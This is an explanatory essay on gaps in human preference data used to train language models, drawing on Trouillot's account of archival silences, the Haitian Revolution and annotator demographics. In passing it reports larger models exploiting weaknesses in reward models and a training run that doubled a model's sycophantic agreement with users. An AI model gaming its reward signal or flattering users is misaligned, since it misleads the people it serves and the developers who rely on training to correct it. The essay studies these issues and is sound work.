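# Archival silences and what human preference data leave out

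## How human preference data are made and used

Human preference data are records of which of several AI responses people judged to be better. The people who make these judgments, usually for pay, are called annotators. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect the data because nobody can write down a rule that separates a kind answer from a cold one, but most people can read two answers and pick the kinder one. A model trained on enough of these judgments becomes more likely to give the kind of answer annotators preferred.

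The data are also a record, and like other records they leave things out. Archivists and historians use the term archival silence for a gap that comes from how people make, keep or use records, rather than from a lack of anything to record. A parish register that lists the marriages of landowners but omits those of their servants has a silence, while one with no entries for a year in which nobody married does not. Silences can be deliberate or accidental, and the historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot traced them to four moments between the making of sources and the writing of history. Scholars have applied such ideas mostly to machine-learning datasets in general. Applying them to preference data is an inference that depends on how the data are made.

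### One message through the pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for turning people's preferences into model behaviour. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes it in two steps. Developers first combine many crowdworkers' comparisons of responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

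Prompts, the user messages that the model responds to, may come from real users, public collections of conversations, or annotators whom the developer has asked to chat with the model. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that writing prompts and comparing responses are sometimes separate jobs. One reason to separate them is that people who judge replies to their own messages may reward flattery. A drawback is that the person judging a reply to a message about grief may not be grieving.

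Next, a model writes the candidate responses, usually two. In a hypothetical pair, response A offers condolences, lists four ways of coping and suggests a therapist, while response B, only two lines long, offers a word of sympathy and asks what happened. "Loss" could mean a death, a miscarriage or a failed business; A assumes a death, while B leaves the meaning open. Developers prefer to take candidates from the model in training or a close relative of it, because each model has its own habits of phrasing and learns less from comparisons of another model's text. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be good, only better than the alternatives shown.

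The pair then goes to an annotator. According to Lambert, professional annotators produce the datasets for the most popular models, and developers often hire these annotators through data vendors. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Companies also show ordinary users two answers side by side and log which one they pick.

The buyer and vendor agree on written instructions, which outsiders rarely see. One exception is the set OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes it as pages of guidance on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Such instructions can decide our example before anyone reads it, because A wins if they favour complete answers and B wins if they favour asking about ambiguous requests.

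The annotator then records a choice on a scale. A five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" has a tie in the middle. The eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work on Claude had no tie, so an annotator who found the replies equally good still had to pick one. Developers commonly reduce the answer on either kind of scale to one chosen and one rejected response before training. This makes slight and strong preferences look the same and leaves out the annotator's reasons. Some datasets keep more information. The one used in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, has a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each response as well as a six-step ranking.

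Developers then throw some of the comparisons away. They discard the most from the early batches of a contract, when buyer and vendor are still working out what they want. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never reach a final model.

### From choices to scores

The comparisons that remain train the reward model, which is usually a language model itself. The traditional design uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

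P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that an annotator picks A over B. r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, and the formula uses it to turn a difference of any size into a probability between 0 and 1. When the scores are equal, the difference is 0, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is one half. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference between them.

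During training, developers know which response won but not the scores, so they adjust the reward model until the formula assigns a high probability to the annotators' choices. If seven out of ten annotators prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. The three who preferred B make the gap narrower, but the formula has no variable for who they were.

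It also assumes that preferences line up on one scale. Lambert objects that they often do not. They shift with time and with the framing of the question, and they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A single number also has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the effects of the annotator's culture and the screen layout. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes a high reward as meaning that most people think the response is good. That is a fair statement of the aim if "people" means the annotators.

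Several developers have moved to generative reward models, which write out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites work showing that these models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. Human annotators still contribute, since NVIDIA trained its version partly on two collections of human comparisons.

The language model then writes responses to a large stock of prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of the annotators. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation, makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons; Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection. When a later user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", the reply has roughly the shape that annotators favoured. The match is only rough because the reward model can give a poor reply a high score. *Nemotron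 3 Ultra* (2026), another NVIDIA report, describes a growing tendency for larger models to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model, making the chosen response in each stored pair more likely relative to the rejected one. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an account of an open training recipe, points out that DPO therefore learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF scores responses that the model has just written.

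### How much of the work preference data still do

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown, and nobody outside the large laboratories can give the figures. Published reports do show which jobs have moved away from human annotators.

Tasks with a checkable answer are now largely checked automatically. A program can run code against tests or compare a sum with the answer key without an annotator. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on such tasks, or on tasks graded against a written rubric, as a standard stage of training. Human preferences are used where there is no right answer to check, as with the message about a loss or the question of which of two tones is kinder.

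Some preference judgments now come from AI feedback, in which a model takes the annotators' place and usually judges by written principles. Anthropic's principles are in a long document, the constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic explained in January 2026 that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The company still pays people to compare answers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, but gives no figure. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the conventional reward model and having the language model grade responses using rubrics, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

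Some preference data involve no human choice. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained on pairs built by a rule and pairs judged by a GPT model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs in which a large model's answer automatically counts as chosen and a very small model's as rejected, 125,000 GPT-judged pairs, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Under the size rule, the large model's reply to our grieving user would win whatever a grieving person thought of it. The data were still not neutral in effect, since the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what the user believes) more than doubled after DPO. The *Rufus-Air* recipe also uses no new human labels. Its scores come from an existing open reward model, so older judgments can continue to influence new systems.

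The nearest thing to a published share comes from NVIDIA. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training that ends with one model learning from several specialist "teacher" models. NVIDIA trained the chat teacher mainly by RLHF, on data that included newly collected preference data. That teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second, while the teachers for reasoning and for agentic work (multi-step tasks with tools) together handled 60% in the first round. These are shares of prompts, not of human labels, and other companies may divide the work quite differently.

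Together, the reports suggest that human preference data play a smaller role than in 2023, when Lambert and colleagues described ChatGPT and Claude as heavily dependent on human-labelled data. Gaps in the data do not necessarily matter less as a result. If a few annotations calibrate an AI judge that grades everything else, an omission in them plausibly has a wider effect than it would in a large, varied set. Human comparisons also remain a common way to test finished models. Lambert reports that Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within roughly eight months of starting to sell such testing to companies.

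### Missing people and missing values

Lambert and colleagues hold that anyone who builds an application with RLHF is accountable for whose preferences it includes and how much each counts. A preference dataset can fail on either point without failing on the other.

Missing people are those the model is meant to serve who gave no judgments. For example, someone whose language no vendor recruits in may well use the model, but the data include none of their judgments.

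Missing values are views that even the people who took part could not record. An annotator might believe that someone in mourning should first sit with family and pray. Neither response A nor response B mentions family or prayer, so she picks B because it at least asks a question. The data record only that B beat A, not what she believes. A tie option would not have helped her, but a comment box might have, if anyone used the comments in training.

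Recruiting the widow would not necessarily bring in the view about prayer. Even a perfectly representative panel of the world's adults could leave no sign of it when choosing between A and B. A group's values can also appear in the data when the group is absent, since an annotator with no religion may prefer a reply that mentions prayer if one is offered. Detecting missing people and detecting missing values also require different evidence. Researchers can find missing people by comparing the annotators with the population, but only if somebody recorded who the annotators were. To find missing values, they need to learn what the annotators would have said under another question or with other candidates, which they cannot learn from the stored choices.

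Omissions from preference data are hard to see in the data themselves. A lost volume in a series of diaries leaves a gap in the dates, but a preference dataset shows no such gap because every entry has a prompt, a winning response and a losing one. Some absences are also not silences, since an annotator who finds two responses equally good has no preference to record. If the scale doesn't allow ties, the dataset will show a preference for her anyway.

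## How historians explain gaps in the record

Historians also have trouble seeing omissions, because a document that nobody wrote leaves no visible gap in the archive. Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist and historian, approached the problem in *Silencing the Past* (1995) by tracing how history is produced, from the first written record to the textbook. He pointed out that "history" can mean what happened or what people say happened, and he opens with a case where what people said changed the meaning of what happened. In March 1836 the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna captured the Alamo, an old mission in Texas. About six weeks later Sam Houston's men beat him at San Jacinto, shouting "Remember the Alamo!" as they attacked. In doing so, they made his earlier victory part of the story of his defeat.

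According to Trouillot, silences enter history at four moments. The first is fact creation, the making of sources, when somebody writes a letter, fills in a ledger or puts up a building. The second is fact assembly, the making of archives. The third is fact retrieval, when writers make narratives from some of what the archives hold. The fourth is retrospective significance, the making of history "in the final instance", when people settle which events matter and what they mean. The moments overlap, and Trouillot meant them as tools for analysis, not as a strict sequence. He also used "silence" as a verb, as in silencing a gun, to stress that gaps come from things people do, whether or not they intend the result.

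### The colonel and the palace

Trouillot illustrated all four moments with the story of one man. In August 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's most valuable colony, began the uprising that ended in January 1804 with Haiti's independence. Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born slave probably from the Congo, commanded a rebel camp within the first months and later became a colonel. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to retake the colony, with secret orders to restore slavery. The leading black officers, including Sans Souci's superior, Henry Christophe, surrendered and took commands under the French. Sans Souci went along with this for less than a month, then deserted with most of his troops and used the northern mountains as a base to fight both the French and his former comrades. The French commander, Charles Leclerc, told Napoleon that he had lost 400 men in one day of the September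 offensive.

When Christophe and the others changed sides again that autumn, Sans Souci refused to serve under men who had fought for the French. Christophe invited him to a meeting, where soldiers bayoneted him and his small guard. About ten years later Christophe, by then king of northern Haiti, completed a palace he named Sans Souci, which Trouillot places within yards of the killing.

Colonel Sans Souci left few traces. Christophe commissioned a portrait of himself, but there is no known picture of Sans Souci. An early witness, a French official captured by the rebels, spent one night in his camp and described him as "a very bad lot". Trouillot's clearest example of a silence in the sources comes from Caribbean plantation registers, which omit many slave births. Infants often died, so planters and overseers found it more practical to wait until a child had reached a certain age before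 recording it. The gap came from this bookkeeping habit and not from an attempt to hide births, which mattered to planters because they affected how much labour they had. Slavery and racism made the habit acceptable. A historian who counts children from these registers will miss many who died young.

Some selection is unavoidable. Trouillot compares the keeper of a register to a sports commentator, who leaves out most of the crowd and the players on the bench because describing everything would make the game impossible to follow.

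Trouillot supports his point about the making of archives by counting catalogue entries. The papers of General Rochambeau, who succeeded Leclerc as French commander, are now in Florida. Their published catalogue has more than fifty entries for Philibert Fressinet, a minor French general, eleven for Christophe and one for Sans Souci, who had forced both armies to change their tactics. Part of this difference is to be expected, because a French headquarters receives more letters from its own generals than from guerrillas. This supports Trouillot's argument, because it shows that the collection could favour Fressinet without anyone censoring Sans Souci. Trouillot defines archives broadly enough to include guidebooks, auctions and the rules of the historical profession. In each, somebody selects whose evidence to keep, on which themes and by which procedures.

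Even so, enough material survived for a short biography. Trouillot wrote his account entirely from sources that exist in multiple copies, such as memoirs and published histories. Earlier writers could have found the colonel's rank, origin and first name in the same books, but most mentioned him without these details. They told the war as a contest between the French and the colonial troops, which made the fighting among the black leaders a distraction. Language mattered too, because nearly all the early histories were in French, while most Haitians spoke only Haitian Creole and could not read. To remedy the silence, Trouillot gave the colonel a section of his own, after a conventional summary of the revolution.

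Christophe's palace, Sans Souci, shows that people can keep mentioning a name and forget the man who bore it. Frederick the Great of Prussia built a palace called Sans Souci at Potsdam six decades before Christophe's coronation, and several foreign writers supposed that Christophe borrowed the name. One biographer, Hubert Cole, wrote in the 1960s that Christophe chose it out of admiration for Frederick, even though it was also the name of an enemy he had murdered. Trouillot thinks it more likely that Christophe meant to absorb his dead rival. He points to a tradition from Dahomey, in West Africa, about a king who built a palace over the body of a defeated ruler and named it after him. Christophe had troops from Dahomey and probably knew the story.

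The evidence for this reading is circumstantial, and Trouillot concedes that the two buildings vaguely resemble each other. But he has a good argument against the Potsdam theory. The German-speaking geographer Karl Ritter visited the palace eight days after Christophe's death and drew it, and he repeatedly called its features European but never mentioned Potsdam. Educated Haitians knew about the colonel but preferred not to dwell on him, because his murder spoiled the story of a united struggle against France.

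In a later chapter, *The Presence in the Past*, Trouillot argues that history needs accurate facts but can get the meaning of an event wrong even when it has them. He takes a more recent example, the history park that Disney planned in Virginia in the 1990s. The park was to have an exhibit on slavery, which Disney promised would be "painful, disturbing and agonizing". Disney had hired historians, and Trouillot accepts that the exhibit could have been as accurate as the average history book. He objected to the relation between the exhibit and its public, mostly white tourists who would pay for a moment of horror about the past in a country where racism continued.

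### A revolution that contemporaries could not conceive

People wrote about the Haitian Revolution from the beginning, so a shortage of documents cannot be the main reason for the silence about the revolution as a whole. In the chapter *An Unthinkable History*, Trouillot argues that most of these writers lacked the concepts to describe what was happening. In 1790 a colonist named La Barre assured his wife that the slaves were obedient, that he slept with his doors and windows open, and that freedom for them was "a chimera". The uprising began some months later. On 30 October 1791 Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founder of the Society of the Friends of the Blacks, told the French assembly that the news had to be false. He argued that fifty thousand slaves could not have gathered and acted together so quickly, that they could not have thought of rebelling by themselves, and that no white or mixed-race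 person was mad enough to put them up to it. He added that French troops would have beaten them.

Once nobody could deny the revolt, politicians variously blamed it on royalists, republicans, the British and free people of mixed race. But in one of the first negotiations, the rebels' leaders asked for three days a week to work their own gardens and for an end to the whip. Trouillot reads these as the slaves' own demands, since they fit neither a royalist nor a revolutionary French programme. He says historians knew of these demands but mostly passed over them, even while searching for outside influences.

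Trouillot finds two habits in later writing about the Haitian Revolution. The first, which he calls erasure, is to leave the revolution out of general works. A Penguin dictionary of modern history that starts in 1789 had no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue, although France lost more men there than at Waterloo. The second, banalisation, he finds mainly among specialists, who break the subject into incidents with small separate causes. In these accounts, one slave ran away because he was hungry and another because his master beat him, so no general resistance is left to explain. Planters had reasoned the same way. Trouillot doesn't accuse modern historians of sharing the planters' politics. Writers with quite different views make these omissions, and he concludes that effective silencing doesn't require a conspiracy.

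"Unthinkable" may be too strong a word. Trouillot cites the *Histoire des deux Indes*, a French work of the period that asked when a black Spartacus would appear, and a 1771 novel that imagined an avenger of the New World, but he argues that these were warnings meant to frighten Europeans into reform. He also acknowledges that Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, the French commissioner who declared slaves free in 1793, had publicly raised the possibility of an armed uprising before one happened. Trouillot's evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a few people could imagine a revolt but almost nobody in public life thought a successful revolution by slaves might happen. That claim is enough for his argument about the sources, because the people who wrote the reports and made the speeches were working with the categories they had.

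Trouillot wrote that silences differ and that people cannot address them all in the same way. For the colonel, he rearranged evidence that was already in print. For the revolution, he offered no new facts but set the opinions of the time beside later histories so that readers could see the same assumptions in both. Columbus's landing in the Americas has abundant sources and celebrations, so Trouillot wrote about the quarrels that the apparent agreement over Columbus had covered up. He welcomed the search for neglected diaries and images, but he warned against expecting more facts alone to produce a better history. For example, historians would have learned very little about what the slaves wanted from another thousand letters by colonists like La Barre.

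### What archives keep and whose words count

Archivists have described how records are lost from their own institutions. Verne Harris, a South African archivist, wrote *Claiming Less, Delivering More* (1997) as his country was rebuilding its archives after apartheid. Rodney Carter's *Of Things Said and Unsaid* (2006) quotes Harris's description of archives as holding a "sliver of a sliver of a sliver" of the documentary universe. The people who create records destroy most of them or let them perish. Archivists then keep only part of what reaches them, and some of what they keep, including digital files, decays.

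Repeated losses can turn a modest bias into a large one. Suppose that half of a government's records survive each of three stages, but only a quarter of its opponents' records do. An eighth of the government's records will reach the reader, but only one sixty-fourth of its opponents' will. The twofold difference at each stage has grown to eightfold, though nobody made a drastic decision. Harris gives no such survival rates, and real ones would vary between archives.

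Carter explains why the losses tend to fall on the same people. Powerful groups create most of the records that reach archives, and they can keep other people out in several ways. The crudest is force, as when a state gags or threatens its critics to stop them from making a statement. Other people speak freely but lack authority, so nobody acts on what they say or treats it as a record. Still others keep their past in a form that archives do not recognise. Carter's example is the oral tradition of Native North American peoples, which archives built around written documents have ignored. A community may therefore keep careful track of a broken promise for generations but have no evidence to present in court.

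Power in this sense explains some gaps better than others. The overseer who left a newborn out of the register was powerful, but he wasn't suppressing a dissenting voice. Carter also recognizes passive decisions, such as when an archive takes in fewer collections because its budget is shrinking. He argues that researchers can sometimes recover excluded people by reading official records against the grain, and that some groups choose to keep their records out of archives.

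### Accidents, false silences and fiction

A researcher who expects to find silences may see them where there are none. Valerie Johnson, a director at the UK's National Archives, calls these "false" silences. Johnson's chapter *Dealing with the silence* (2018) describes a reader who tells an archivist "But you must have it" and suspects a lazy search or a cover-up, when the document never existed. Carter's review of the book containing the chapter, *The Silence of the Archive*, reports co-author Simon Fowler's related argument that gaps seem worse to users who arrive with fixed ideas about which records should exist. Fire, war and damp also destroy records regardless of whose they are, although a rich institution can better afford copies and a dry building.

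Trouillot is open to a version of this criticism. He holds that every record has silences, because no account can include everything about an event. If so, finding a silence in a particular record is no discovery. He recognized this and wrote that the general lesson that some events enter history and others don't is "ultimately useless". A useful claim has to name what is missing and the step at which it was lost. It also needs evidence from outside the gap, because otherwise a historian cannot tell whether a person was silenced or was never there. Leclerc's letter about the 400 men, for example, shows that Colonel Sans Souci mattered to the French, whatever the catalogue of Rochambeau's papers might suggest.

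Archives can also contain false records. Johnson warns of "false voices" and cites Harris, who listed security police files from the apartheid years and found misinformation mixed with what he called "horrible truth".

A more philosophical objection is that historians who treat every source and narrative as the product of power have no way to tell history from fiction. Some theorists accept this conclusion. Trouillot calls them constructivists and says that their view, taken to its logical end, makes a historical narrative one fiction among others. He rejects both this view and the opposite one, that historians simply uncover the past and power does not affect the result.

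Trouillot makes two arguments in reply. The first is that historians must follow rules when they claim that a story is true. He imagines publishing a story about American troops massacring five hundred Roma in a German prison at the end of the Second World War, and inventing Soviet and German documents to support it. He would have produced "a fake" rather than a novel, because he would have claimed historical truth and broken the rules for claiming it. The second argument is that events leave material traces, such as bodies, buildings, censuses and diaries, which limit what anyone can credibly say. Trouillot adds that calling history the winners' story doesn't explain how they came to win, or why different winners give different accounts.

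This answers the charge that any account is as good as another, but it doesn't settle disputes between accounts that all fit the traces. His own explanation of the palace's name is one such account. He argues for it from a map, a legend and the balance of probabilities, using phrases like "chances are" and "more likely". Historians ordinarily handle such cases this way, and the method depends on readers being able to tell which statements come from documents and which are guesses. Carter draws a similar line when he criticises a chapter in *The Silence of the Archive* that seems to welcome forgeries as further versions of the past. He says that an account that contests the records of the powerful is very different from deliberate falsification.

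### From archives to training data

Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) apply archival ideas to machine learning in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*. They examine the huge collections of text, mostly from the web, that language models train on before being tuned to human preferences, and they call these collections informal archives. Archivists decide which documents are worth keeping, a process they call appraisal. Desai and colleagues argue that dataset builders do the same thing with automatic filters but usually think of it as engineering.

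A technical rule for filtering text can carry a judgment about people. The builders of C4, a widely used web collection, removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad words". A later investigation found that the rule missed much harmful language and removed disproportionate amounts of text that mentioned sexual minorities or was written in African American or Hispanic-aligned English. Other builders filter for "quality", often by keeping text that resembles Wikipedia, and researchers have found that such filters select against writing from poorer, less educated and rural areas. These early choices spread when others reuse a collection. Academics made the BookCorpus collection for a model that compared sentences, Google reused it to train its language model BERT, and others followed. Versions still circulate, although the original makers no longer distribute it.

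Desai and colleagues don't claim that a pretraining dataset is a full archive. Archivists document where their material came from, while most pretraining datasets have little or no such information. Drawing largely on archival practice, they propose that builders record what they excluded and why, provide search tools so that outsiders can see what a collection holds, and involve affected communities in setting the selection criteria.

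Filtering alone cannot explain the gaps in preference data, because developers also arrange for the judgments to be made. Trouillot's scheme starts early enough to cover that step. It has reached computing through projects such as *Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition* (2022), which cites him and concerns the indexes and descriptions that help people find documents in colonial archives. Few people, if any, appear to have applied his four moments to preference data, so the mapping below is an inference. It reuses the earlier examples of the grieving user and the ten annotators who split seven to three.

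| Trouillot's moment | His example | Stage in preference data | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making of sources | Planters leave newborns off the register | Recruitment and questions | A widow whom no vendor recruits; a view about prayer that neither response reflects |
| Making of archives | One catalogue entry for Sans Souci, over fifty for Fressinet | Screening and storage | Judgments that a developer discards; reasons that nobody saves |
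| Making of narratives | Writers pass over known facts about the colonel | Pooling and training | The three annotators in ten who preferred response B |
| History in the final instance | Foreign writers trace the palace's name to Potsdam | Publication and reuse | Knowledge of whose judgments a "human preference" dataset contains |

The mapping mainly helps separate problems that need different repairs. Recruiting the widow would fill one gap in the first row, but the view about prayer would still be missing. That second gap resembles the case of the revolution, where more reports from the same observers would not have helped. Chatbot training is far less grave than slavery, and the two cases are alike only in that the categories were in place before anyone recorded anything. The three annotators who preferred B are more like the colonel. They gave their judgments, but these can be recovered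 only if the developer stored individual answers and not just the majority's.

Some of Carter's kinds of exclusion also apply to preference data. An annotator who explains her choice in a comment box speaks without authority if no one uses the comments. Someone who would naturally answer with a story or a proverb cannot do so on a five-point scale. Force, the first of his mechanisms, has no obvious counterpart in an ordinary comparison task.

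Developers vary in how much they keep. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among its open questions who supplies the judgments and whether disagreement between annotators is noise or a signal. A 2026 survey with the same title singles out PRISM, a public dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, because it records participants' demographic and cultural details, and contrasts it with datasets that treat differences between users as noise. Researchers can return to the individual answers in PRISM, much as Trouillot returned to the old memoirs. Few people outside a company can do that with judgments the company bought and kept private.

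### Where the parallel breaks down

Developers commission preference data for a purpose, whereas historians seldom commission their sources. The Haitian Revolution would have happened even if nobody had written about it, so a historian can ask whether the catalogue of Rochambeau's papers reflects how much Colonel Sans Souci mattered in the war. A preference between two responses does not exist in the same way before a person reads them. A widow may have firm beliefs about mourning but no opinion of two replies about it until she sees them, and her opinion may then depend on how the question is worded. Trouillot's distinction between what happened and what people say happened is therefore harder to apply to preference data, because there is no complete set of prior preferences to check a dataset against.

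A dataset's purpose also makes some omissions reasonable. A company that wants a model to write better database queries can recruit only database engineers without silencing people who have never used a database. The same engineers would be a poor source for how a model should respond to someone who is grieving. Whether an omission matters depends on how the developer uses the data, which can change after collection, as it did with BookCorpus.

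The other big difference is that most of the people missing from preference data are alive. Trouillot could only rearrange what Sans Souci's enemies and a few later writers had left, and no method will produce Sans Souci's own account of why he fought on. A developer can ask the widow, if she is willing, what she would like to read after a death, and can let her write the reply herself if she dislikes both of those offered.

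## Who is recruited to give feedback and who is not

Somebody has to recruit the widow before a developer can ask her what she would like to read. Preference data comes from four main sources: contractors hired by vendors, workers on open crowdwork platforms, survey panels, and the ratings and clicks of ordinary users. A woman who speaks no English, left school early and shares a phone with her daughter would have trouble joining the first three groups, and could join the fourth only if she could afford mobile data.

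### The routes and their filters

Data vendors often want people who have done the work before. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of preferences over conversations that mix text and images, came from 30 full-time annotators with substantial experience on leading commercial models. They worked eight hours a day from Monday to Friday, a schedule that excludes anyone who can spare only an hour in the evening. Their estimated pay was $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, well above Beijing's minimum wage of $3.66.

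Some filters meant to benefit existing workers keep newcomers out. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human comparisons, used annotators from the vendors Scale AI and Translated. Scale AI restricts new sign-ups so that people already on its platform spend less unpaid time looking for jobs. Requiring a track record can also exclude newcomers. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), a study of memory in language models, required its annotators to have earned more than $50,000 on the freelance marketplace Upwork, passed a short interview in English, shown experience of labelling AI data and answered nine of ten trial questions correctly. The job paid about $10 an hour. These annotators compared outputs to evaluate a system, not to train one, but a developer could set the same conditions for training data.

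Crowdwork platforms are open to more people in principle, but those who post tasks can narrow the pool with a few settings. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), *Nano* (2022) accepted only workers in English-speaking countries who had Amazon's "Master" qualification, at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of 90% or more. Even before such filters, MTurk's workforce was lopsided, with 75% of workers in the United States and 16% in India, according to a 2018 study cited in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025). The mix may have changed since then.

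Survey panels make it easier to recruit by age or sex, because the panel company already has these details. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) first hired 21 people through the panel company Prolific, all with a computer, fluent English and some teaching experience. To improve the balance, the researchers then added seven men and seven people aged 50 or over. The median age of the final 35 was only 34.

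Recruitment filters people by schooling and age even when nobody sets a rule about either. For *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 61 annotators compared human-written and model-written ways out of moral dilemmas. All had a degree, 59% were British or American, and three were 65 or older. Payment is another filter, since a platform can only hire people it is able to pay. There seem to be no good figures on how many people this excludes.

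Ordinary users can give feedback without going through a vendor. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a screenshot in which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two replies, and they presume that the answers train a later reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 article on whose culture and values the method carries, reports that OpenAI's users could give feedback in 193 countries as of January 2024. This figure doesn't show how many users do.

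### The early pools at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best public descriptions of annotators at large laboratories are now several years old. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI surveyed its annotators for a project on summaries and found them "more likely to be White and American". InstructGPT had a very different pool, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes as about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

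OpenAI chose its labelers with a test of how they handled sensitive content, including whether they agreed with its researchers. It also wanted a team that could together spot offensive language about many groups. For legal reasons it could not hire by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. Their answers showed how confident they were about judging a group, not whether they belonged to it.

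*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) divides Anthropic's early annotators into 115 general workers and 28 "select" workers. Anthropic recruited them in the United States through MTurk and later Upwork, and the select workers received more advanced instructions over Slack. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that Anthropic looked for sophisticated and varied conversations rather than filtering these workers by how often they agreed.

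| | InstructGPT, 19 survey respondents | Anthropic, 115 general workers | Anthropic, 28 select workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Aged 55 or over | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| Aged 65 or over | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |
| No disability | not reported | 92% | 89% |

The InstructGPT column comes from a voluntary survey that fewer than half the contractors answered, so each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, or about four people each. Lodoen and Orchard generalize from this to say that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals make up 50% of OpenAI's crowd workers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) similarly describes Anthropic's early annotators as 68% White, but that figure covers only the 28 select workers. Among the 115 general workers, 82% were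 White.

Older people and people with disabilities are scarce in every column that covers them. Only one of Anthropic's 115 general workers reported difficulty seeing, and none reported difficulty hearing. The ethnic and national mix varied much more between the pools, even though the two companies were building general assistants for much the same public. The mix seems to have depended on the choice of vendor and country.

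Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the model to a particular group of annotators, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Those customers were not typical either, because most had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees. About 96% of the prompts were in English. Less information is available about later models. *Decoding Alignment* quotes Anthropic's statement for Claude 3 that it works with "several data work platforms", which engage and manage the workers.

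### What annotators report about the work

OpenAI also asked the InstructGPT annotators what they thought of the job. All 19 respondents thought the instructions were clear, and all were glad to have done the task. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral. Six found the work repetitive. These are good results, but the employer ran the survey, and about 20 contractors didn't answer. Some may have been busy and others unhappy.

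The published statements cover clarity, enjoyment, repetition, pay and overall satisfaction, but not whether an annotator ever had to record a judgment she disagreed with. That could happen, because during training OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and researchers settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, the people who gave them, and the payment all influenced the preferences they collected.

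Journalists have reported worse conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a January 2023 *Time* article, which reported that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic, and a December 2024 *SFGate* report on a lawsuit accusing Scale AI of widespread wage theft. The Kenyan work involved toxic content rather than the comparison of two polite replies, and the wage theft is an allegation. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Scale AI says that its pay is fair and competitive and that trained staff review pay disputes. Translated describes a formal process for appealing bad ratings. The vendors wrote these descriptions themselves, so they are weak evidence of what the work is like.

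Conditions for annotators may be improving in some places. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of interview and survey research, finds that practitioners are more aware of the need for diverse annotators. Some teams have tried new pay structures, mental health support and better contact between engineers and annotators. Pay and the freedom to use their own judgment also affect which annotators stay. If some leave because they find the instructions offensive, later data will include fewer judgments from people like them.

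### Two attempts at a broader sample

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for about 70 minutes. The 75 countries in PRISM's description are where the participants were born. For the UK and the US, they drew samples of at least 300 people matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 country studies, with quotas to stop Europe and North America from filling every place.

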